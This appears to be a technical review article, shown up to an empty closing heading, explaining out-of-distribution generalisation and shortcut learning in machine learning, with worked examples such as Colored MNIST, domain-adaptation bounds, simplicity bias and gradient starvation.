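# Out-of-distribution generalisation and shortcut learning in machine learning

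## What it means to generalise beyond the training distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to keep performing well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Many models do this less well than their test scores suggest, often because of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a pattern that predicts the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. For example, an image classifier may identify cows by the pasture behind them. It will then do well on most photographs of cows but badly on a photograph of a cow on a beach.

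### Learning from a sample and testing on one

In supervised learning, developers give a model examples, each an input x (an image, say, or a text) paired with a label y (the right answer). A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs match the labels. Theory treats the examples as draws from a probability distribution p(x, y), the training distribution, which gives every pair of input and label a probability. Developers would like a model with low risk, meaning a low average error over the whole distribution. They hold only a finite sample, so they minimise the average error over the sample instead. This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary way of training. It looks for the model f that makes

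(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where n is the number of training examples and the loss ℓ measures how bad the prediction f(xᵢ) is when the right label is yᵢ. Every example has equal weight, and nothing in the sum depends on how the model arrives at its outputs.

A low value of this sum is not enough to show that a model will do well on new examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes an extreme case, a model that memorises each training image with its label and later looks the label up. Its training accuracy is perfect, but it can only guess the label of a new image. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set, a practice that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. If they split one dataset at random, the test examples are independent and identically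 distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution as the training examples. Such test data are called in-distribution (ID).

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which an i.i.d. test score is a sound estimate of a model's average error. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; the examples must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* estimates how many are enough. Each test answer is either right or wrong, so the measured error rate over n examples has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n), which is 0.01 for 2,500 examples. To be roughly 95% confident that the measured error rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, two standard deviations must fit within that margin, which takes 10,000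 examples. A stricter bound that also holds for finite samples raises the number to about 15,000.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the guarantee from i.i.d. testing as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not cover data from anywhere else, and even within the training distribution a high average can hide a small group of inputs on which the model nearly always fails. D'Amour and colleagues compared models that came from the same training procedure, had equivalent i.i.d. scores and differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, they found that such models could perform very differently on stress tests, which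 probe particular kinds of behaviour.

### Four ways in which data can shift

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a distribution other than the training distribution. No method could handle every case this definition includes. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, the inputs stay exactly the same but all the labels flip, so that cats now count as dogs and dogs as cats. Nobody could detect this change from the inputs, and a previously perfect classifier would be wrong every time. Generalising therefore requires assuming that something stays fixed. The usual names for kinds of shift correspond to different assumptions about what stays fixed. They are based on two ways of writing the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), where p(y | x) is the probability of a label given an input.

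In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation p(y | x) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Brightness and contrast change, but a pedestrian should still be labelled as a pedestrian.

In **label shift**, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Since the detector is the same, the patient population must have changed. If this is label shift, pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray. The true rate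 may exceed 5%, since a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. Assuming covariate shift would be a mistake, because p(y | x) also rises during an epidemic, when a patient with a cough is more likely than usual to have pneumonia.

In **concept shift**, the relation between input and label changes. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), certain hazy patches on a chest X-ray that were once labelled "bacterial pneumonia" might be labelled "COVID-19 pneumonia" after 2020. This definition compares the labels that the same input receives under two distributions, so it needs inputs that occur in both. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) show that the definition breaks down when the ranges of possible inputs do not match, and they propose a more general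 measure. For example, if no night-time image can occur in training, the training distribution has no labels for such images to compare with later ones.

The fourth kind is a **shift in a spurious correlation**. The input has a core feature, which the intended rule uses, and a spurious feature, which predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes a question-answering dataset in which 90% of the correct answers include an irrelevant date. A language model could learn to treat answers with dates as correct, and then insert dates into answers that don't need them.

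Shifts that break a spurious correlation overlap with the other kinds. If the core feature fully determines the label, breaking the correlation changes only which inputs occur, so the shift is formally a covariate shift. If the spurious feature carried extra information about the label, p(y | x) changes as well, and the shift is formally a concept shift.

### Stars, moons and four sets of decision rules

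Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the standard account of shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* and illustrate it with a deliberately simple experiment. They generated 4,000 training images of 200 by 200 pixels, half showing a star and half a moon. Stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the top left or bottom right. They then trained a three-layer, fully connected neural network to tell the two shapes apart.

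Any trained model implements some decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and Geirhos and colleagues arrange the possible rules in four nested sets:

1. All possible rules. Most of them are useless, such as "answer *star* if the image contains a white pixel", since moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that solve the training data. These include overfitting rules, which give the right output on the training images and fail on new images from the same distribution.
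3. Rules that also solve an i.i.d. test. At least three qualify here: judging by shape, judging by location, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
4. The intended rule, which also works on OOD tests. For most people that is shape.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third set but not the fourth. No i.i.d. test can separate the three candidates, because location and size predict the label in the test images just as they did in training. The researchers therefore made 2,000 more images in which stars and moons could appear anywhere. The network had learned location, so its accuracy fell from 100% on the training images to 51.0% on the new ones, about what guessing would give.

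They also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. In this design, the network then averages the results over the whole canvas, which discards most information about position. It scored 100% on both sets of images. This rules out the location rule, but the network could still have been counting white pixels, which would have passed the same test. Because an OOD test gives evidence only about the features it varies, detecting that rule would require images with randomised sizes.

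### What makes a correlation spurious

Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Someone who wanted to sort the same pictures by where the object sits would call location the intended feature and shape the distraction.

The meaning of "spurious" also depends on purpose. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, in which two quantities vary together by chance or because a third drives both. Machine learning researchers seldom use the word this way. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) classified 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more often, researchers judged a correlation by its practical effects, and many gave several reasons for calling it spurious. These reasons were that the correlation fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant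 to the task (104), does harm (80), or is one a human would not use (53).

These criteria can conflict. Tides and the brightness of the night sky correlate because the phase of the moon drives both. A statistician would call this correlation spurious, but it is stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do fairly well. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so mentions of those groups predict toxic text. Bell and Wang treat this correlation as true and stable, but a moderation system that relied on it would penalise people for innocently mentioning who they are.

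There is a decent practical case for calling a correlation a shortcut if it fails on one test. Anyone can observe a test failure, whereas the causal structure behind a collection of photographs is almost always unknown. A careful test also changes one thing at a time, as the test with randomised positions did, so a failure points to a particular feature. A hospital about to install a model cares whether a correlation holds among its own patients, whatever the reason.

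Against this, Bell and Wang argue that if models had to generalise to every distribution, all correlations would be spurious, since each one fails in some distribution. Even the correlation between shape and label fails if someone swaps the labels "star" and "moon". *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves, for a class of regression models, that reliance on a spurious feature trades off against test loss, so it can improve ID performance. Where it does, developers who expect deployment data much like their training data would lose accuracy by removing that reliance.

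The objection seems right, but it still allows a more modest claim. A large drop in performance on a test that varies one feature is good evidence that the model relied on that feature. To call the feature spurious, one must also argue that the test resembles conditions the model ought to handle.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) includes those conditions in a formal definition. It defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but adds none during deployment. This definition is precise but narrower than ordinary usage. In the stars-and-moons images, shape alone determines the label, so location adds no information once the shape is known. Location is therefore not spurious under this definition, although it is the textbook example of a shortcut.

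The definition better fits a dermatology case from D'Amour and colleagues. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the picture, so the ink can add information beyond what the lesion shows, and the most accurate model on ID data has to use it. A high i.i.d. score therefore conflicts with the desired behaviour, unlike in the stars and moons example, where a network that judged by shape would also have scored 100%. The looser sense of "spurious", a property that predicts the label in training without being reliably tied to it elsewhere, covers both cases.

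### Overfitting, shortcuts and missing knowledge

A model can fail on new data without using a shortcut, for example because it has overfitted. An overfitted model fails on an i.i.d. test because it has learned patterns peculiar to individual training examples. A model that uses a shortcut passes that test and fails only when a shift breaks the pattern, so collecting more i.i.d. test data will not reveal the problem. Researchers use the term "overfitting" loosely, and Bell and Wang note that they also apply it when a model relies on any correlation that does not hold at test time.

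A model can also fail because the right answer depends on information absent from all its training data, such as an event after training ended or the contents of a private document. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a "knowledge gap" in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*. No rule learned from the training data would supply the answer, but looking up the fact would. The stars-and-moons network did not have this problem, because every training image showed a shape.

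A model that relies on a shortcut can still generalise. Image classifiers label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence, though no such patterns appeared in their training data. Geirhos and colleagues regard this as generalisation in a direction nobody intended.

### The training stages of a language model

The stars-and-moons network had a single training distribution. Large language models have several, because developers train them in stages.

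In **pretraining**, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text, which usually includes web pages, books and computer code. The text itself supplies the labels, so nobody has to write them. The objective is still ERM, because training minimises the average loss over all these predictions.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** continues training on a smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good responses. The model learns to imitate the responses token by token. These examples determine much of the format and style of the finished model's replies.

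**Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards** trains a model on its own attempts instead of example answers. Developers choose problems whose results a program can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with automatic tests. The model produces complete attempts, called rollouts, and the program rewards the correct ones. The training algorithm then makes the choices in the rewarded rollouts more likely. If the program checks only the final answer, it also rewards faulty derivations that happen to reach the right number.

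In **chain-of-thought reasoning**, a model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so it can work out a partial result and use it later. Many developers train models to do this with RL.

When a model is trained in several stages, an input can be OOD for one stage but not another. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which can be in-distribution for pretraining but OOD for supervised fine-tuning. If the model fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, but it may well know how to write the code. Developers also disclose little about many pretraining datasets, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a test lies outside the training distribution.

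## Why training data alone cannot single out the intended rule

In the stars-and-moons images, shape and location predicted the label equally well, so nothing in the training data favoured the intended rule. In other datasets, a spurious feature predicts the label more accurately than the core feature does, so the rule with the lowest training error relies on the spurious feature. Neither more data from the same distribution nor a better optimiser will change that.

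### Colored MNIST

The standard example is Colored MNIST, a dataset that Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) to test a training objective of that name. They started from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and turned it into a task with two labels:

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
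2. With probability 0.25, this label flips. The result is the final label, which the model has to predict.
3. The image becomes red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, except that the colours swap with a probability that depends on the environment (a source of data with its own distribution).

The swap probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. One can therefore calculate how often each cue gives the right label, taking the two training environments to be equally large:

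| Rule | Training 1 | Training 2 | Pooled training data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Judge by colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

A model can also combine the two cues. For a given label, errors in shape and colour are independent, so the model can add their evidence as log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities). The sum starts near zero because the two labels are about equally common. Shape adds ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 towards the label it indicates, and colour adds ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73.

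If the cues agree, their log-odds add up to 2.83, a probability of 94%. If they disagree, colour outweighs shape by 0.64, and the label that colour indicates has a probability of 65%. The best predictor on the pooled data therefore predicts the label that colour indicates on every image, and shape affects only its confidence. It is right 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, get the same result from a version that reduces each image to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. They work with exact probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The best predictor is also badly overconfident in the test environment, where its squared loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero and so favours neither label.

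Real networks come close to these figures. Over ten runs of ordinary training, Arjovsky and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The training accuracy is above the 85% that shape and colour allow, so the networks had probably also memorised some individual images. The test accuracy is above the 10% that following colour every time would give, so they sometimes departed from the colour rule. Networks trained on greyscale versions scored 73.0% on the test, near the 75% ceiling. This shows that the networks could learn the shape rule, but someone had to know that colour was the problem and remove it.

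The original data contain a hint about the intended rule, because the reliability of colour differs between the two training environments and that of shape does not. ERM loses this information when it pools the examples. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that data from different sources do not naturally come shuffled together; researchers choose to shuffle them. Even if the environments are kept separate, identifying the intended rule requires the assumption that a cue which has been stable so far will stay stable.

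### Attraction, switching and failure

The result depends on the large amount of label noise in Colored MNIST. Li (2026) works out how in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, using a model with one core cue and one shortcut cue. The strength of a cue is the share of examples in which it agrees with the label minus the share in which it disagrees. A strength of 1 means the cue is always right, 0 that it is no better than a coin flip, and −1 that it is always wrong. The core cue has strength γ in every environment. The shortcut's strength ρ varies, with an average of ρ̄ in training.

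The learner is a logistic regression that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the cues and is trained with a penalty on large weights. Li uses it to distinguish three events that people often conflate when discussing shortcuts.

Attraction means that training gives the shortcut a positive weight. Li proves that this happens even when the core cue is perfect, provided that ρ̄ is between 0 and 1. The logistic loss keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in answers that are already right, and the shortcut adds confidence wherever it matches the label. But the core cue has the larger weight and determines every prediction, so the model makes no errors in any environment, including one where the shortcut is reversed.

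A switch occurs when the core cue is noisy and ρ̄ exceeds γ. The shortcut then has the larger weight, and the model follows it on every input. In a new environment, the model makes more errors than the core rule if the environment's ρ, written ρ_test, is below γ. The difference in error rate is (γ − ρ_test)/2. If ρ_test is below zero, the model does worse than guessing.

In Colored MNIST, γ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The strength of colour is 0.6 and 0.8 in the two training environments, which gives an average of 0.7, and −0.8 in the test environment. All the conditions hold:

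| Event | Condition | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to the shortcut | ρ̄ > 0 | 0.7 > 0 |
| Switch to the shortcut rule | ρ̄ > γ | 0.7 > 0.5 |
| Failure relative to the core rule | ρ_test < γ | −0.8 < 0.5 |
| Failure relative to guessing | ρ_test < 0 | −0.8 < 0 |

The formula gives an extra error of 0.65, the difference between the error rates of 0.90 for colour and 0.25 for shape. With clean labels, γ would be 1 and no switch could occur, because ρ̄ cannot exceed 1.

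In a new environment where colour was right 80% of the time, the same colour-based model would beat the shape rule by five percentage points. So to predict whether a model that has learned a shortcut will fail, one also needs to know how accurate the shortcut is where the model will be used.

Li also shows that more training data makes a learner more certain to choose the shortcut. If the learner picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on n training examples, it picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−n(ρ̄ − γ)²/8). With the values from Colored MNIST, that probability is at least 39% for 100 examples and at least 99.3% for 1,000.

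This simple model assumes that the two cues mislead independently, which is true of Colored MNIST by construction but may well be false of photographs. It also takes both cues as given, whereas a real network has to learn to recognise digits from pixels but needs almost no learning to detect colour. Networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn (simplicity bias), so a real one may classify by colour even when ρ̄ is somewhat below γ.

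### Underspecification

The ten networks trained on Colored MNIST reached similar test accuracies, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points, as expected if one wrong rule fits the training data best. If several rules fit equally well, the random seed can instead determine which one a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues found this in their stress tests and call such a training procedure underspecified.

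Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example in which the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph of a cat or dog. A rule that names the animal correctly whatever the pixel's colour fits the training data perfectly, but so does a rule that names it correctly when the pixel is red and gives the opposite answer when the pixel is yellow.

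This is a modern version of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. If "grue" means green until some future date and blue afterwards, then every green emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Similarly, the training data do not exclude the strange pixel rule, though nobody seriously expects a network to learn it. If the network learns the sensible rule, it does so because of the learning algorithm's built-in biases.

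With real data, the alternative rules are less absurd, and which one a model learns does seem to depend on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images gave almost no indication of these differences between the copies.

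Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a more recent kind of system. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that transcribes speech, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six different seeds. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed mainly affected the order of the examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training (dropout). The six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

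A developer who chose among the six models by ID score would have picked the one that did worst on Common Voice. Six runs are too few to conclude that the best ID model is usually a bad choice. A version with four times as many parameters had a smaller spread over three seeds, 0.06 points against 2.66.

Retraining with several seeds is therefore a useful check for underspecification, but it can't detect the problem in Colored MNIST because all the models make the same mistakes.

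### A bound on error under a new distribution

Learning theory can limit how much worse a model does on new data, given certain quantities that relate the two distributions. The best-known result is from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. A learner chooses a rule h from some class H using labelled examples from a source distribution S, and then applies it to a target distribution T. For every h in H,

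ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are the error rates of h on the target and the source.
- d(S, T) is a divergence between the two distributions of inputs, which the paper calls the HΔH-divergence. For any two rules in H, take the share of inputs on which they give different answers, once under S and once under T. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these shares over all pairs of rules.
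- λ is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single rule in H achieves.

Estimating the divergence requires only unlabelled inputs. With m inputs from each distribution, the bound gains the term 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) and holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Here v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of the class's flexibility. The added term shrinks towards zero as m grows.

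To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Colored MNIST shows that this bound can be uninformative. Shape and colour disagree on 32.5% of the pooled training images and on 70% of the test images, so half the divergence is 0.70 − 0.325 = 0.375. The shape rule has the lowest total error across training and test, so λ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The bound for the colour rule is therefore 0.15 + 0.375 + 0.5 = 1.025, which is uninformative because no error rate exceeds 1. The bound for the shape rule is 1.125, although its true error is 0.25. The last two terms are the same for every rule in H, so the bound can rank rules only by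 their source error, and it ranks the colour rule above the shape rule.

Another difficulty is that λ includes error on the target, which nobody can measure without target labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use an example to show that λ is still needed even when the source and target inputs look very similar. Suppose closely spaced points along a line are numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. The learner may choose any cutoff and predict 1 on one side and 0 on the other.

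Packing the points more tightly makes the divergence between source and target arbitrarily small. The shift also counts as covariate shift, because no input occurs in both distributions and so no input's label changes between them. Yet a rule that fits the source mislabels nearly all of the target.

A cleverer algorithm would not help, because the learner would have received exactly the same labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs if the even-numbered points had all had the label 0. Any rule's error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The paper proves that neither a small divergence nor a small λ alone is enough for a guarantee, even under covariate shift; the two together are enough.

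But requiring a small divergence is often too strict. The two cat-and-dog rules of Aaronson and colleagues agree on all the training photographs. If every test photograph has a yellow pixel, they disagree on all of them, and the divergence is as large as possible. The bound is then useless even for a classifier that ignores the pixel. Aaronson and colleagues prove a different guarantee for rules that depend on only a few input features. It requires the training and test distributions to match only on the features that the true rule or the learned rule uses, and everything else may change arbitrarily.

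This covers the classifier that ignores the pixel, but not a network that classifies Colored MNIST images by colour, because the relation between shape and colour changes in the test data. Knowing whether the condition holds requires knowing which features the true rule uses, and that is again an assumption about the world.

In a more cautious approach, described in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), an algorithm compares its training data with unlabelled test inputs and either rejects the test inputs because it detects a shift or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its test error. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient algorithms of this kind to broad classes of regression problems. The guarantees still depend on λ, so they offer little protection if the labels change while the inputs stay the same.

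## Why gradient descent favours easy features

In Colored MNIST, networks follow colour because it predicts the training labels better than shape does. But networks also tend to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias comes largely from gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

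### A simple feature that crowds out better ones

To make "simple" precise, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets from features whose simplicity they could measure. Their measure is the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. In a "linear" feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one piece separates them. In a "k-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in k bands along a line, so separating them takes k − 1 pieces.

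One dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs, and each predicted the label perfectly on its own. Replacing a feature's values with those of randomly chosen examples breaks its link to the label, which shows whether a trained network relies on it. The network did no better than chance when the linear feature was replaced, but replacing all the slab features at once changed neither its performance nor its confidence. Yet networks with the same architecture reached 100% accuracy using the slab features when they were trained on data without the linear feature.

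The result also held for images. Each picture showed a handwritten digit above a small photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image classifiers used only the digit, although one, GoogLeNet, could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In another dataset, the linear feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while the other features, now with seven slabs, still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the linear feature and scored about 95% on in-distribution test data. Their training accuracy was 98% or higher, so they had probably memorised many of the noisy examples instead of learning the slabs. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and two other training settings did not help. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even without distribution shift.

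Shah and colleagues also tried two common ways of making models more robust. An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks, but none of these networks used the slabs, so their average did not depend on them either. In adversarial training, networks learn from inputs altered slightly to cause errors. This made the networks somewhat more robust, because they combined several simple features, but they still did not use the complex ones.

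Counting straight pieces measures the simplicity of artificial features like these. Nobody has a similar measure for the background of a photograph, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that real spurious features are simple.

### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) proposed an explanation for why a network stops after learning the easy feature in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In what they named gradient starvation, the most frequent features in a dataset prevent the network from learning others that are rarer but equally informative.

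Let the label y be +1 or −1. The easy feature is x₁ = ay and the hard one is x₂ = by, where a > b > 0. Both predict the label perfectly, but the easy one gives a stronger signal. The model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at zero.

1. The margin is the label times the output, m = aw₁ + bw₂. It is positive when the model is right.
2. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). It falls at the rate s = 1/(1 + e^m) as the margin grows. This s is also the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.
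3. With very small steps, gradient descent therefore changes the weights at the rates dw₁/dt = as and dw₂/dt = bs.
4. Both rates contain the same s. The easy feature contributes a²s to the growth of the margin and the hard one only b²s. Once the easy feature has made the margin large, s is close to zero and both weights almost stop growing.

These equations have the solution m + e^m = 1 + (a² + b²)t, with w₂ = bm/(a² + b²). The table shows the weight of the hard feature and its rate of growth for b = 1, first with an easy feature of strength a = 3 and then without one.

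| Time t | Hard weight, easy feature present | Its growth rate | Hard weight, easy feature absent | Its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.102 | 0.44 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.010 | 2.18 | 0.102 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 4.57 | 0.010 |

At time 10, the model with both features gives the right label a probability of 99%. If the easy feature then reverses, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 97%. Longer training would help little, because the hard weight would take almost 300 million units of time, instead of 10, to reach 2.18.

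*Gradient Starvation* (2020) turns this into a general definition. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the model's response to the second at the end of training. The toy model meets this definition if training includes weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²). Training then settles where bs = λw₂. Strengthening the easy feature reduces s, which in turn reduces w₂. The paper proves a similar result for two features of unequal strength whose learning interacts, in very wide networks, which behave almost linearly during training.

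In an experiment with two-dimensional data, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both dimensions. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate the classes, though only by a narrow gap. The network then used only the horizontal dimension. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

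A method called spectral decoupling did restore it, by penalising large outputs instead of large weights. This stops the easy feature from pushing the margins so high that no gradient remains for the other feature. However, the method depends on the examples having different mixtures of features. It would not help in the toy model above, because every example has the same margin and the penalty would shrink both weights in proportion.

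Starvation can also be useful. If the dominant feature still works in the test data, ignoring weaker ones can prevent overfitting.

### Geometric and statistical skew

In all these cases the spurious feature is simpler or stronger than the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked whether training would still go wrong without such an advantage. They studied tasks in which a linear rule based on the core feature is always right, while the spurious feature has only two values and is sometimes wrong. Linear classifiers still relied on the spurious feature, for two reasons.

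Geometric skew concerns the max-margin classifier, which has the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches this classifier if the classes are separable and training runs long enough. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that fitting more examples requires a longer weight vector, probably because a larger sample includes harder cases. The counterexamples, in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, are few and so contain fewer hard cases.

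A small example shows the consequence. Suppose that, after multiplying by the label, the hardest majority example has a core value of 1 and a spurious value of 2, and the hardest counterexample in the sample has a core value of 4 and a spurious value of −2. To give both examples a margin of at least 1, a classifier that uses only the core feature needs the weights (1, 0), a vector of length 1. The weights (0.4, 0.3) give both examples a margin of 1 with a length of 0.5. The max-margin classifier therefore uses the spurious feature. It misclassifies a counterexample with a core value of 1 and a spurious value of −2, because the margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the training data had included one such counterexample, the max-margin classifier would have ignored the spurious feature.

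Statistical skew occurs even when the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature, because training stops before reaching that classifier. Suppose the core feature always equals the label, while the spurious feature equals the label in 90% of examples and its opposite in the rest. The first step of gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the spurious one.

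The exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss, allows an exact solution for the weights. The ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.70 at time 1, 0.26 at time 100 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000. It falls because the core weight keeps growing slowly while the spurious weight levels off at ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10, without ever shrinking. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in such tasks the relative influence of the spurious feature fades only as 1/ln t, and that it remains larger for stronger correlations. In this example the model still classifies all the training combinations correctly, but at time 1 it would fail on a counterexample whose spurious feature was twice as strong as in training.

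To separate the two effects in real networks, the researchers made two copies of every image in a set, one with the spurious feature aligned with the label and one with it opposed. They then duplicated the aligned copies until these outnumbered the opposed copies ten to one. Duplicates cannot change the max-margin classifier, so this adds statistical skew without geometric skew. Networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the spurious feature, for both handwritten digits and photographs.

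### Fast directions in the neural tangent kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to describe what makes a feature easy. For each pair of examples, this kernel measures how much a small training step on one changes the model's output for the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set. For a very wide network trained with squared loss, the error in each pattern shrinks independently as e^(−ηkt), where η is the learning rate, k is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, its error has fallen by 99% when the other's has fallen by only 37%.

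Lim and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues for linear networks and clustered data. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, the eigenvalue for a cluster is V + πd², where π is the cluster's share of the data, d is the distance of its centre from the origin, and V is the average variance within clusters. When most examples share a spurious feature, they form large clusters, and the network learns the directions of those clusters first.

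Being learned first matters in this model because the other directions do not catch up when examples vary within their clusters. The final weight of a direction is πd/(V + πd²). Take two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data, both at distance 1. With no variance within the clusters, both weights are 1. With a variance of 0.5, they are 0.64 and 0.17. The final weights depend more on cluster size as the variance grows.

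Spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs, can reduce a shortcut in a linear network without eliminating it. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes very strong, the relative weights approach those of a model trained with squared loss, which still favour the larger clusters. The pull towards ever larger margins is therefore not the only cause of shortcuts in such a network.

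Lim and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, a deep image classifier, on two image datasets, including Waterbirds, in which 95% of the training images show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. The labels implied by the shortcut matched the kernel's leading directions better than the true labels did. However, the researchers found the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. The kernel's spectrum is also an imperfect guide to a trained model, because a larger distance d speeds up learning but can lower the final weight.

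### A linear feature before an XOR rule

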